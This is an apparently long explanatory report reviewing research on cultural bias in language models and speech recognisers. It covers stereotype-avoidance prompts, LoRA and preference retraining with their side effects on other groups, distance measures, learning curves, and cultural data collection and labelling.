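For factual questions, though, the benefit can be large. In *Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering*, Poulenard, Karmim and Barrière (2026) tested models on Latin American culture. They supplied facts from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between people, places and things. This removed 72% of the model's errors, or 78% when they designed the graph with the test in mind. Retrieving ordinary documents removed slightly more. A deployer that knows which questions its users ask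 can choose documents with those questions in mind, so even the higher figure may be realistic for a narrow service.

### Telling the model to avoid stereotypes

Country prompts and web pages can both bring in clichés, so a deployer might add an instruction to avoid stereotypes. *Prompt Engineering Techniques for Mitigating Cultural Bias Against Arabs and Muslims* (Asseri, Abdelaziz and Al-Wabil, 2025) reviewed eight studies of such methods and reported reductions in bias of up to 87.7%. Those studies used very different measures, and a lower bias score doesn't measure what else the instruction suppressed.

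Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025) examined that side effect in *Bias Mitigation or Cultural Commonsense?* using SOBACO, a Japanese test that pairs stereotypes with cultural knowledge. In one pair, Sato and Suzuki are a man and a woman in a relationship, and the model has to say which of them is the woman. In the stereotype version, the model is told only that Suzuki has hit Sato, so the right answer is "unknown". In the cultural version, it is told that Sato celebrated Shichi-Go-San at three and seven. Girls celebrate this festival at those ages and boys at five, so Sato is the woman.

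The researchers tried four prompts on ten models:

- a plain warning to avoid social bias
- a request to give reasons for every option before choosing
- a request to identify and explain the stereotyped option, followed by the question
- a request to answer, then remove any stereotypes and answer again

The last two reduced stereotyping most and also damaged cultural knowledge most. In the worst case, accuracy on the cultural questions fell by 75%. Across all models and prompts, larger cuts in bias tended to go with larger losses of cultural accuracy (rank correlation 0.61, where 1 is a perfect match). Accuracy on general common-sense questions barely changed, so a developer who tested only those questions would have missed the damage.

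This is probably because a warning about stereotypes makes the model less likely to draw any conclusion about age, sex or rank, so it answers "unknown" more often. "Unknown" is always right for the stereotype questions and usually wrong for the cultural ones. The models were older, and most were weak on the cultural questions to begin with. GPT-4o-mini got 38.5% right, when guessing would have given 33%. DeepSeek's reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, had the best cultural score (67%) and a fairly low bias score, so avoiding stereotypes and using cultural knowledge don't always conflict. Yamamoto and colleagues did not test a prompt that asks for both, such as "avoid stereotypes, but use what you know about Japanese customs".

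### Who declares the culture?

If users have to name their own culture, the work falls on the people the default serves badly, many of whom won't know that a default exists. Someone in Leeds gets British suggestions without asking, while someone in Kano has to state a location, ask for a local answer and check whether they got one.

A deployer can set the country so that users don't have to. This works well for local facts such as public holidays, but a single setting won't fit everyone in a mixed city. The system could also guess each person's culture from their name, accent or language. This requires the least effort from users, but the guess will be wrong for many migrants and minorities. If the guess is hidden, users can't correct it, which is also a problem with any hidden rewriting of requests.

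Knowing a user's country, even correctly, gives little information about that person. Surveys describe populations, and models match them best when prompted to predict what a typical citizen would say. If a woman in Amman asks whether to take a job in another city, a model that answers for the typical Jordanian may stress religion and her family's approval. She may want that advice, but she may also be asking because she disagrees with her family.

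The safest use of a declared country is for matters that the country determines. Wedgwood and colleagues give the example of whether a 20-year-old is old enough to drive, where the answer should be the same however the prompt mentions the country. Using the country for food, festivals and forms of address is also reasonable, as long as the user can easily ask for something else. On questions of faith, family or politics, the model should rely on the views the user has stated, and ask if they haven't stated any. A product that stores a user's country should display it and let the user delete it.

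## What does retraining fix, and what does it damage?

Retraining changes the model's weights, so a user in Kano doesn't have to know about a British default or write a prompt to get around it. It can also teach the model facts that no prompt could draw out. But a model normally uses the same weights for everyone, so a change made for one group can alter the answers other groups receive.

### The options and their cost

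Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is the cheapest method in wide use. A language model consists mostly of large grids of numbers, called matrices, that transform the text step by step. LoRA leaves each original matrix W alone and adds a small trained correction:

W + (α/r)BA

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. At rank r = 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Multiplying B by A gives a matrix the size of W, but training sets only 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the original. The correction can therefore combine only 16 independent patterns. The fraction α/r controls its strength. Together, the trained matrices B and A are called an adapter, which a deployer can store separately, load for some requests and remove if it causes trouble.

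Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. It can make larger changes, but it needs far more memory, and each version is a complete copy of the model. The model can also lose abilities that the new examples don't cover, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

Preference training uses pairs of answers, one judged better than the other. A common version, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one, without a separate reward model. The training can use LoRA, so most of the extra work is in producing and judging the pairs. Judging is especially hard for cultural questions, because Nigerian and British raters may prefer different answers to the same question.

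Continued pretraining resumes the first stage of training on a large body of new text, such as millions of pages in Amharic. It suits a model that lacks the language or the knowledge, while fine-tuning suits one that has the knowledge but rarely uses it. The developer usually has to mix in older text so the model doesn't forget what it learned before, then repeat the post-training.

Retraining from scratch is by far the most expensive option. It lets the developer change everything, including how the model splits text into pieces, one of the stages where Yang found unequal treatment of dialects. But a new model trained on equally unbalanced text would probably have the same bias.

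Most of the experiments below used LoRA or something smaller, so they are better evidence about cheap retraining than about the expensive kinds.

### Measuring the gap between a model and a population

To tell whether retraining has brought a model closer to a group of people, researchers need to compare the model's answers with the group's. One useful measure is the normalised Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance.

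Suppose a survey question has three answers in order: "not important", "fairly important" and "very important". Among people, the answers split 60/30/10. The model, asked many times, splits 10/60/30. The calculation adds up the shares from the low end and compares the running totals:

| Running total | People | Model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| First two answers | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
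| All three answers | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The gaps sum to 0.7. The largest possible sum on a three-point scale is 2, when all the people are at one end and the model is at the other. The normalised distance is therefore 0.7 ÷ 2 = 0.35, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst possible score.

This measure detects errors that an average would miss. If half the people choose the first answer and half choose the third, a model that always chooses the middle one has the right average, but its distance is 0.5.

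### Do models favour their home country?

*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) used this distance to compare three models: Gemma3-12B from Google in the United States, Bielik-11B from the Polish consortium SpeakLeash, and Qwen3-4B from Alibaba in China. The number before the "B" in each name is the model's size in billions of weights.

The researchers built 63 personas from combinations of country, sex, age and education, each matching at least ten real respondents in the World Values Survey. They asked each model to answer as each persona 100 times, rating how important God is in the persona's life from 1 to 10. The survey wave had no Polish data, so they used Slovak data instead. The table shows the average distances.

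| Model | Chinese personas | Slovak personas | American personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik (Poland) | 0.173 | 0.249 | 0.288 |
| Gemma3 (US) | 0.199 | 0.306 | 0.293 |
| Qwen3 (China) | 0.436 | 0.286 | 0.348 |

No model did best on its own country, and Qwen's result for China was the worst in the table. About half of Chinese respondents answered 1, but Qwen mostly gave 7 or 8 on their behalf. The researchers suspect that human raters in post-training preferred respectful answers about religion, which taught Qwen to avoid low numbers. This is plausible, but they didn't test a version of Qwen from before post-training.

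The paper reports that Gemma answered 7 for nearly every persona, whatever the country, but its figures don't fit that description. The Chinese average is 2.8, so always answering 7 would give a distance of about 0.47, more than double Gemma's score. Gemma must have given many Chinese personas lower numbers.

One question about religion can't establish a general rule, but the *DiSCo* tests of everyday choices point the same way. In those tests, models from two countries all leaned towards Britain and the United States. Factual knowledge may be different. *CulFiT* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested models on everyday facts about 16 countries and regions. An older Qwen model scored 60% on China, ahead of America's Llama 3.1 (57%) and France's Mistral (48%), but scored lower than both on the United States. A model's origin may therefore affect what it knows more than the values it expresses.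 A Chinese company that chose a Chinese model could get better local facts and still get answers about religion that few Chinese people would give.

### Helping five groups at the expense of others

Czolgowski and Iyasele then tried to repair Bielik and Qwen. For each model, they trained a LoRA adapter on the five personas it clearly served worst. Bielik's five were all American, and Qwen's were all Chinese men.

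Each training example contained a persona, a survey question and the most common answer from that persona's group. Bielik trained on 1,180 examples and Qwen on 1,003, and each run took at most 15 minutes on a single graphics processor. The researchers left out every question about religion, so the question about God tested whether the learning carried over to a new subject.

Bielik moved closer to all five American targets, by 16.8% on average. But it moved away from the Chinese personas, which it had served best, by an average of 50.2%. The distances in this table follow from the published averages:

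| Personas | Distance before | Distance after | Improved | Worsened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 American targets | 0.34 | 0.28 | 5 | 0 |
| 12 other Americans | 0.27 | 0.27 | 6 | 6 |
| 23 Slovaks | 0.25 | 0.22 | 20 | 3 |
| 23 Chinese | 0.17 | 0.25 | 3 | 20 |

Bielik had learned to give higher numbers in general. That was right for the American targets and for most Slovaks, whose country is also fairly religious, but wrong for most Chinese personas.

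The 50.2% figure sounds worse than it is, because Bielik started so close to the Chinese answers. Even after training, it was slightly closer to the Chinese personas (0.25) than to the American ones (0.28), and its distances from the three countries were more equal than before. But the average distance across all 63 personas rose slightly, from about 0.23 to 0.25, and the largest distance for any persona rose from 0.365 to 0.439. After training, the worst-served persona was Chinese men over 65 with little schooling, and the five worst-served were all Chinese and aged 50 or over.

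An overall test would not have detected the Chinese loss. The average change across the 58 personas outside the target group was not statistically significant, because the Slovak gains cancelled out much of that loss.

Training an adapter for Qwen only on Chinese answers did not improve the model's match to the five Chinese personas it targeted. The match worsened for four and barely changed for the fifth. The average worsening was 13.9%, which, with only five personas, was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The match to the other Chinese personas worsened by 27.6%, while the match to the American personas improved by 13.5%.

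The paper's explanation conflicts with its results. The discussion section proposes that the adapter pushed Qwen towards lower, more secular numbers and that Qwen's earlier post-training counteracted this, but the results show Qwen's answers for the Chinese targets moving higher. A general upward shift also fits the other results, because it would improve answers for religious Americans and worsen them for secular Chinese people.

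It's odd that secular people's answers would teach a model to give higher numbers for God. The adapter may have learned which numbers to favour instead of people's values. Survey questions differ in how many options they have and in whether 1 means "agree" or "disagree", so the most common answers to 200 unrelated questions could push a model towards higher numbers. The same could have happened to Bielik, for which higher numbers happened to be right. Training Bielik on the same examples with the answers shuffled would be a simple check. If it still improved on the American personas, the improvement didn't come from learning about Americans.

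The side effects more likely come from Bielik's training examples than from LoRA itself. Every example described an American, so training didn't penalize making the same change for every persona. Czolgowski and Iyasele attribute the side effects to LoRA, arguing that an adapter can't distinguish the personas that need a higher number. But the correction BA acts on an input that includes the persona, so its effect can differ between "China" and "USA".

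### Closer answers, but fewer of them

In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) found that training on many countries at once, a possible fix for the problem caused by training on one, did a different kind of damage. They trained six models on survey answers from 20 people in each of 14 countries and tested them on other respondents. A model got full marks for matching the answer of the person it was imitating, and partial marks for a nearby answer on an ordered scale. All six models improved, by roughly 2 to 12 points out of 100.

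The researchers also measured diversity, meaning how much a model's answers to a question differ between personas from different countries. A score of 0 means every persona gets the same answer. The table also shows the average number of different answers each model used per question.

| Model | Diversity before | Diversity after | Answers used before | Answers used after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 17.5 | 5.7 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
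| Llama 3 | 21.6 | 10.0 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 | 24.5 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5 | 31.2 | 5.1 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3 | 21.3 | 10.0 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Mistral | 26.9 | 5.7 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| People | 37.9 | – | 3.6 | – |

Leaving American and Australian answers out of the training data didn't prevent the collapse. Diversity still ended below 11 for every model, and Gemma's fell to 0.5.

When a model uses barely more than one answer per question, it answers almost the same way whether the persona is a Nigerian teacher or a New Zealand farmer. High diversity isn't good in itself, though, since a model that answered at random would also score high on diversity.

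The paper also warns that minorities within a country may lose out, citing results for the Nigerian group that each model matched worst. It reports this damage in every model family, but its figures are more mixed. With the full training data, three models improved for this group and three got worse, including Qwen2.5, which fell 27%. All six got worse when the researchers left out the American and Australian answers, so removing Western data evidently doesn't guarantee a better result for Nigerians.

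### Why do the answers collapse?

Zhang, Xu and Zhang argue that the models learned to follow the majority. Before training, the models gave the most common human answer about 40% of the time. Afterwards they gave it 48–58% of the time. People give it 50% of the time, and the researchers treat anything higher as excessive conformity. But a model that always followed the majority would score 100%, and these models mostly settled on one answer per question that often wasn't the most common one.

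When the survey asked respondents how much they trust people of another nationality, 54% chose "somewhat". Nearly all the trained models chose "not very much" every time. The researchers see this as a cautious middle choice that stays close to most people's answers, but always answering "somewhat" would have scored higher under their own scoring method.

They also propose a deeper cause. Neural networks tend to find simple solutions that use few independent patterns, so training may keep the large differences between cultures and drop the small ones. This tendency, called low-rank bias, is a property of training in general, not of LoRA in particular. As evidence, the team listed the most active units in each layer before and after training. In most cases, fewer than 10% of the units on the first list were also on the second. This shows that training reorganised the model, but it doesn't explain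 the collapse, because a model that has begun giving everyone the same answer might use fewer units as a result. The researchers don't present this evidence as proof of cause.

Part of the collapse may come from how software picks an answer. A model assigns a probability to each option. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely option, while sampling picks at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the likely options. Suppose a model has learned perfectly that people split 60/30/10 among three answers. Greedy decoding gives the first answer every time. Sampling at a temperature of 1 reproduces the real split, and at 0.7 it gives about 69/26/5.

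The training examples matter too. If they contain only each group's most common answer, a model that learns them perfectly will be certain of that answer, and sampling can't bring back the others. In principle, then, a perfectly trained model would behave like this:

| Trained on | Greedy decoding | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Each group's most common answer | One answer | One answer |
| Individual people's answers | One answer | Close to the real spread |

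Only training on individual answers and then sampling from the model could preserve the spread of answers, and neither study did both. Zhang, Xu and Zhang trained on individual answers but used greedy decoding. Czolgowski and Iyasele sampled at a temperature of 0.7 but trained on the most common answers.

Greedy decoding probably explains much of the remaining gap between the models and people, because the human score of 37.9 includes ordinary disagreement between individuals. But greedy decoding can't by itself explain why diversity fell during training, since the researchers also used it to test the untrained models. The trained models may have learned, correctly, that a person's country and age predict less about their opinions than stereotypes suggest. Their most likely answer would then be the same for most personas.

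But if the models had learned the real spread of opinion, greedy decoding would have produced the majority answer almost every time, and it did so only about half the time. The training data may be partly responsible. The researchers chose respondents to keep the answers varied, so the most common answer in training wasn't necessarily the most common among the public. They could easily test whether decoding explains the lost variety by checking the probability that each trained model gives to every option. If those probabilities resembled the spread of human answers, changing the decoding would restore most of the lost variety without more training.

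### When training on one culture helps others

Retraining can also have good side effects. In *Affinage efficace des paramètres pour l'adaptation des grands modèles de langues* (2026), Le Bellier trained a separate version of the 7-billion-weight model OLMo for each of six countries. Le Bellier then tested every version on multiple-choice questions about everyday life in all six countries, such as what preschool children in Spain usually have as a snack.

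Le Bellier used soft prompts, which are even smaller than most LoRA adapters. The model's weights stay fixed, and training adjusts a short string of numbers that the model processes along with the user's text. Prompt-tuning puts these numbers in front of the text, and prefix-tuning puts them into every layer of the model.

Every prefix-tuned version beat the original model on every country, on average. Training on Iran raised Iran's score from 62% to 79% and Algeria's from 55% to 66%. Prompt-tuning trained about a thousandth as many parameters and still raised each country's own score by between 6 and 18 points. It usually raised other countries' scores too, but less reliably. The versions trained on Spain, Mexico and South Korea all did worse on Iran than the original model.

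The results often varied by five to ten points between runs, so the smaller gains may be due to chance. It's also unclear whether the models learned about culture or just got better at answering with a single letter. Le Bellier tested this by training a version on the same questions with the country names removed. It scored lower than the original model on all six countries, and Le Bellier takes this as evidence that learning the format isn't enough. But without a country name, "what is a common snack for preschool kids?" has no single right answer, because each of the four options is right somewhere. The training had taught the model to guess, and it scored 28% on its own test, where chance is 25%. Multiple-choice questions about an unrelated subject, such as chemistry, would have made a better comparison.

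*CulFiT*, the method that Feng and colleagues developed, also spread its benefits widely. It works in stages:

1. A stronger model writes questions and good answers from collections of cultural facts.
2. The model being trained answers the same questions.
3. The stronger model splits both answers into separate facts and lists what the trained model left out or got wrong.
4. The model trains on these corrections, in English and in local languages.
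5. It then trains on pairs of better and worse answers with DPO.

The researchers applied this to Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, using LoRA for all training. On the test of everyday facts, each model improved for 15 of the 16 countries and regions. Llama's score fell slightly for South Korea, and Qwen's fell slightly for Algeria. Scores on general reasoning tests held steady or rose. Llama's score rose from 12% to 20% for West Java and from 8% to 12% for Ethiopia. But its score for the United States also rose, so the gap between the United States and Ethiopia shrank only from 74 points to 73.

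Facts may spread more easily than values because facts about different countries don't conflict. A model can learn what Ethiopians eat for breakfast without becoming wrong about Spain. But if it gives the same rating for the importance of God in every country, changing that rating to fit Ethiopia can make it wrong for Spain.

A model can learn to make that adjustment, at least partly. In *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models*, Xu, Leng and colleagues (2024) introduced CultureSPA, a method that needs very little outside data. They had Llama 3 write about 13,000 survey-style questions and answer each one with and without a country in the prompt, for 18 countries. They kept the cases where naming the country changed the answer, and trained the model on the answers it gave with the country named.

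When the prompt named the country, retraining raised the average match with real survey answers from 66.2 to 67.3 out of 100. The match improved for fourteen countries and worsened for four, including Ethiopia. A variant that first asked the model to compare cultures reached 68.0. These gains are small, but they add to the benefit of cultural prompting. However, the score compares each model answer with the country's most common answer, so a model whose answers had lost all variety could still score well.

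The choice of training examples made a big difference. When Xu and colleagues trained the model on questions where naming the country had not changed its answer, its answers moved closer to those of countries such as Canada and Britain and further from those of countries in Asia and Africa. Answers that never change are often the model's Western default, so training on them reinforces that default.

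### Limiting the harm

Training a model on many cultures together (joint training) rewards it for using the country in the prompt. In the CultureSPA experiments, one model trained on all 18 countries scored 67.3, while separate models for each country averaged 66.8.

Other results are less consistent. *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared joint and separate training on tasks such as detecting hate speech in Arabic and threats in Bengali. Joint training was worse in four of five languages with one set of survey-based training data, but better in three of five with an expanded version of the same data. The collapse in *Aligned but Flattened* also happened under joint training, so mixing countries isn't enough to preserve variety.

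Another approach is to penalise harm directly. Czolgowski and Iyasele propose adding a second term to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

total loss = error on the target groups + λ × distance from the other groups

The weight λ determines how much harm to other groups the developer will accept for a given gain. At zero, training is the same as before. At a very high value, training would concentrate on matching the other groups and do little for the targets. The researchers haven't tested the penalty, and it would protect only the groups on the developer's list. With their 63 personas, it could have protected Chinese pensioners but no one in Nigeria. Setting λ is partly a moral choice, because someone has to decide how much loss to one group is acceptable for another group's gain.

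Separate adapters avoid part of this trade-off. CultureManager, the system built by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, trains one LoRA adapter per culture. When a text arrives, a program called a router asks the model which culture the text belongs to, then loads the matching adapter, or none if nothing fits. For an 8-billion-weight Llama model, this raised the average score in all five languages. The scores are F1 scores, which count both missed cases and false alarms:

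| Language | Original model | With a cultural prompt | With CultureManager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 31.0 | 56.3 | 57.2 |
| Bengali | 48.2 | 49.3 | 51.5 |
| Chinese | 30.0 | 27.6 | 49.6 |
| Spanish | 48.4 | 52.6 | 54.7 |
| Turkish | 44.1 | 57.4 | 61.7 |

A prompt did almost as well as the adapter in Arabic and cost far less, but in Chinese it made things worse and only retraining helped. Deployers should therefore try a prompt before paying for training.

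The router picked the right culture more than 95% of the time on most tasks, but the texts for the different cultures were in different languages. Telling apart people who share a language, such as Moroccans and Jordanians or Scottish and English customers, would be much harder. When the router guesses wrong, the user gets the wrong adapter, probably without knowing it.

Using a separate adapter for each group prevents harm to other groups, but not harm within the group. If Bielik's new adapter had been loaded only for Americans, the Chinese personas would have lost nothing, but half of the other American personas would still have got worse. Qwen's adapter would still have harmed the Chinese users it was meant to help.

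Retraining for an unrelated purpose can also damage cultural knowledge. Developers often train models to give consistent answers in every language, which is useful for chemistry but not for emergency phone numbers, which depend on where the user lives. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (2025) found that existing methods of doing this consistently improved the transfer of general knowledge but weakened locally appropriate answers. The researchers recovered part of the loss by adjusting the model's internal signals at particular layers while it ran, so much of the local knowledge was still in the model, though some appeared to be permanently lost.

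### From small models to real products

Nearly all these experiments used models with between 4 and 12 billion weights, far smaller than the leading commercial chatbots, and results from small models don't always hold for larger ones. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues repeated some of their tests on a Llama model with 70 billion weights. Before being trained on survey values, it scored much higher than the 8-billion model in Arabic (65 against 31) but lower in Bengali (33 against 48). The training helped the small model in Arabic but slightly harmed the large one. The 50.2% loss for Bielik's Chinese personas is therefore a poor guide to how much harm similar training would do to a large chatbot.

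The tests also differ from ordinary use. A model answering a survey as a persona has to give a single number or letter, but when someone asks it about a job abroad, it writes several paragraphs, which can present more than one view. A model that gives the same survey answer for every persona might still mention other views in its advice.

The results apply most directly to deployers who fine-tune a small public model to produce a label or score, such as a hate-speech filter or a tool that rates job interviews. Like the models in the study, these systems give one short answer per case, and their deployers can train an adapter as quickly and cheaply as the researchers did. A deployer that trains such a tool on Scottish speakers should check the scores of Nigerian and Indian speakers before using it, and keep the old version in case those scores have fallen.

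## What new data would help, and on what terms should it be collected?

When a speech recogniser makes more mistakes with one accent, retraining it on more recordings of that accent works only if a shortage of recordings caused the mistakes. Good recordings are expensive, and speakers give up time and some privacy to make them, so a developer should look for the cause before collecting any.

### Finding the cause

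Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split each group's errors into three parts:

- Variance comes from having too few examples. A model that learns from 400 recordings picks up accidents of those 400, and a different 400 would have taught it something slightly different.
- Bias, in the statistical sense, comes from an unsuitable model, such as one too simple to fit two accents at once.
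- Noise comes from missing or unreliable information. If a recording is too faint to settle which word the speaker used, even a perfect model will sometimes guess wrong.

More of the same data reduces only variance. Reducing statistical bias requires a different model, and reducing noise requires more information about each case. The errors on the Scottish bank customers' speech are probably due to noise, because the recogniser did much better when it had the whole recording as context. More Scottish training data might help a little, but giving the recogniser longer chunks of audio would be much cheaper.

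Chen and colleagues leave out another cause, biased labels. If transcribers "correct" Nigerian English into British English, a model that learns perfectly from their transcripts will do the same, and training it on more of them will only make it do so more consistently.

### Learning curves

A learning curve shows how a group's error rate falls as the number of training examples, n, grows. Chen and colleagues use this formula:

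error = αn^(−β) + δ

The first term shrinks as data accumulates. α sets its size and β sets how fast it shrinks. The second term, δ, is the error that would remain with unlimited data because of noise or an unsuitable model.

In an invented example with α = 2, β = ½ and δ = 0.05, the formula becomes error = 0.05 + 2/√n:

| Examples | Error that more data can remove | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 10% | 15% |
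| 1,600 | 5% | 10% |
| 6,400 | 2.5% | 7.5% |
| 160,000 | 0.5% | 5.5% |

Each fourfold increase in examples halves the part of the error that more data can remove. The first 1,200 extra examples cut the error by 5 points, and the next 4,800 cut it by only 2.5 points. The total error never falls below 5%.

New data therefore helps most for the group with the least data. Suppose a developer has 160,000 recordings of one accent and 400 of another, and both follow this curve. Adding 1,200 recordings of the rarer accent cuts the gap in error rates from 9.5 points to 4.5, while adding 1,200 of the common accent changes almost nothing. But if the rarer accent's error rate had a floor of 12%, no number of recordings would bring it below that.

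Before collecting new data, a developer can estimate how much it would reduce each group's error. The developer trains the model on random portions of the existing data, of different sizes, measures each group's error on separate test cases, and extrapolates the trend to larger datasets. The error that would remain no matter how much data was added is the hardest part to estimate, because at realistic dataset sizes most of the error is the kind that more data would remove.

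Chen and colleagues tried this on gender and ethnicity, not culture, but the method applies to any groups whose errors a developer can count. One model used US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000. Increasing its training data from 1,000 to 10,000 examples cut the gap between men and women in the rate of missed high earners by 40%. With the full dataset, that gap was 6 points. Chen and colleagues estimated that unlimited data would reduce it to about 4 points, but would not reduce the gap of about 8 points in the rate of low earners mistaken for high earners.

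A second experiment shows that counting each group's examples is a poor substitute for plotting the curve. The researchers predicted deaths in intensive care from clinical notes. Hispanic patients had the lowest error rate, although they made up only 3.4% of the data and white patients made up 71%.

Learning curves need correct answers to compare against, so they suit transcripts and local facts. A developer can't use them to estimate how much data it would take to fix a default value, such as putting a career before caring for a parent.

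### Text and speech

Te Hiku Media, a tribal radio station in the far north of New Zealand, has built a speech recogniser for te reo Māori, the Māori language. In *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024), the station's team reports that the training data grew from about 400 hours to 5,000 while the word error rate fell from 27% to 10%. The team also changed the type of model, so the improvement can't be attributed to the new data alone.

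Adding more data may later have caused a fault. Many native speakers in the station's region pronounce "wh" as "h", so "whakarongo" (to listen) sounds like "hakarongo" but is still spelled with "wh". The team built a new version of the recogniser that would not lose text when the speaker changed. It had a lower overall error rate but began to misspell these words, writing "whakamua" (forward) as "haka mua", which is gibberish. The team suspected that the cause was the 930 hours of English it had added, in which an "h" sound is usually spelled with the letter "h".

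The team fixed the fault by adding about 90 hours of regionally varied Māori speech and more than 500 hours of synthetic speech that switches between languages. Because the team added both at once, nobody can tell which one fixed the fault. But the amount of data was not the problem, since the faulty version had more data than the one before it.

The setting of the speech matters as well. *The Esethu Framework* (2025), which proposes ways to govern data for low-resource languages, lists an earlier collection of Bible readings in ten African languages. A speech recogniser trained on careful readings of scripture may do badly when a farmer describes a diseased crop over the phone. *Swivuriso* (2025) describes a newer 3,000-hour collection in seven South African languages, designed to cover farming and healthcare as well as general speech.

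*Swivuriso* is part of African Next Voices, a project led by Maseno University in Kenya, the University of Pretoria and Data Science Nigeria. The project aims to record tens of thousands of hours of speech in up to 20 of Africa's most spoken languages. Meta says in *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) that it gave funding and other resources to several such efforts. Meta's support for Common Voice, Mozilla's open speech collection, helped more than 170 new language communities join, more than doubling the number taking part.

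Natural African American English is scarce in the recordings that voice products make, because Black users have learned to change how they talk to these products in order to be understood. Howard University, a historically Black university, found this when it worked with Google on African American English. Developers who try to fill the gap by collecting more product recordings would mostly get more of the adjusted speech.

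### Cultural labels on existing data

A developer can also label the data it already has. For *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a language model from their company, Cohere, to tag 5.6 million samples from public datasets. They released the result as CultureMarkers. The tags record whether a sample has cultural content and what kind, as well as its subject, task, language and the place it concerns.

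The researchers wanted to know where cultural content disappears during a model's development. They tagged data of the kinds that developers use at each stage:

| Stage | Dataset | Share with cultural content |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | CulturaX | 65.0% |
| Post-training: instructions | Dolci | 12.1% |
| Post-training: preferences | UltraFeedback | 17.9% |
| Post-training: reasoning | OpenThoughts | 0.8% |

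Sahu and colleagues describe a consistent decline in the cultural share of data across training stages, but the share is larger in the preference data than in the instruction data. The first drop, after pretraining, may also be smaller than reported. They tagged whole documents from pretraining but only the users' side of the post-training data, and a long document is more likely to contain a cultural reference, such as a mention of a festival. The figure for the reasoning data is easier to believe because nearly nine-tenths of those samples are maths problems.

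They then tried two uses of the tags on versions of Tiny Aya, a model with 3.35 billion weights. In one trial, they trained the finished model further on only the samples with cultural content. In the other, they trained the base model, which had no post-training, on the full dataset with the tags written into each example as markers. For instance, a question about what gift to bring to a wedding in Egypt would carry one marker for the place, "Egypt", and another for social behaviour, and the same markers would come before the answer. Half of the questions had no markers, so the model had to learn to infer them.

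The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points. For the markers, the change is relative to the same base model trained on the same data without them.

| Test | Cultural samples only | All samples, with markers |
|---|---|---|
| Social norms (NormAd) | +0.2 | +8.0 |
| Stereotypes (BBQ) | 0.0 | +6.0 |
| Everyday local facts (BLEnD) | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| General knowledge (GlobalMMLU) | −1.6 | +2.3 |
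| Maths (MGSM) | −5.0 | 0.0 |

Training on the cultural samples alone barely improved the model's handling of culture and made it worse at maths. Adding the markers gave much better results on social norms and stereotypes but slightly worse ones on local facts, as one would expect if markers help a model use what it has learned without teaching it anything new. The markers also gave the subject, task and language, so the cultural tags may not explain all of the improvement, and results from a single small model are weak evidence about larger ones.

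People often disagree about which content is cultural. When Sahu and colleagues had three people tag the same samples, agreement on the cultural tag ranged from 0.24 in French to 0.57 in Korean, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement about the place was above 0.7 in every language except Korean.

*Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) found something similar when people from five African communities marked cultural passages in 199 AI-generated stories. Only 16.8% of the distinct passages were marked by more than one person. This figure understates agreement, because highlights of the same phrase that ended at different words counted as different passages. Still, a developer that kept only passages marked by more than one person would discard about five-sixths of them. It would do better to keep everyone's labels and record each person's community.

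### Preferences

There is no correct answer to whether a chatbot should mention faith to a grieving user, so preference training relies on what people choose. A rater usually sees up to four answers to the same request and picks the best. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, found that this method misses many preferences because the candidate answers are too alike.

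In one example, a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would like an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If all four candidate answers are secular, a religious rater can only pick the kindest or clearest of them, and the dataset records another vote for a secular answer.

To see how much people's preferences vary, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests and chose among four answers to each. Most of the requests tested the two dimensions from Tao and colleagues' map of values, traditional versus secular and survival versus self-expression. For these, the researchers offered one answer from each end of a dimension, one balanced answer, and the default answer from Meta's Llama model.

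In all five countries, substantial numbers of people preferred each combination of values. When 21 models answered the same requests in English, almost all their scores fell in the secular, self-expression corner. The range of the models' scores included only 41% of the people's scores. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, and some gave more traditional answers in Hindi.

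The researchers then checked how often a set of four answers from one model contained at least one of each underrepresented type:

| Type of answer | Four separate answers | Four answers written to differ |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 15% | 60% |
| Survival | 30% | 53% |

Drawing more answers separately is a slow way to fix this. If a model gives a traditional answer 4% of the time, a set of four will contain at least one about 15% of the time, because 1 − 0.96⁴ ≈ 0.15. Reaching 60% would take more than 20 answers, too many for a rater to compare. Raising the temperature didn't reliably help either, since more varied wording doesn't necessarily mean different values.

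Asking the model to write all four answers together worked much better. The prompt, "Generate four responses that represent diverse values", named no particular values. The researchers call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely.

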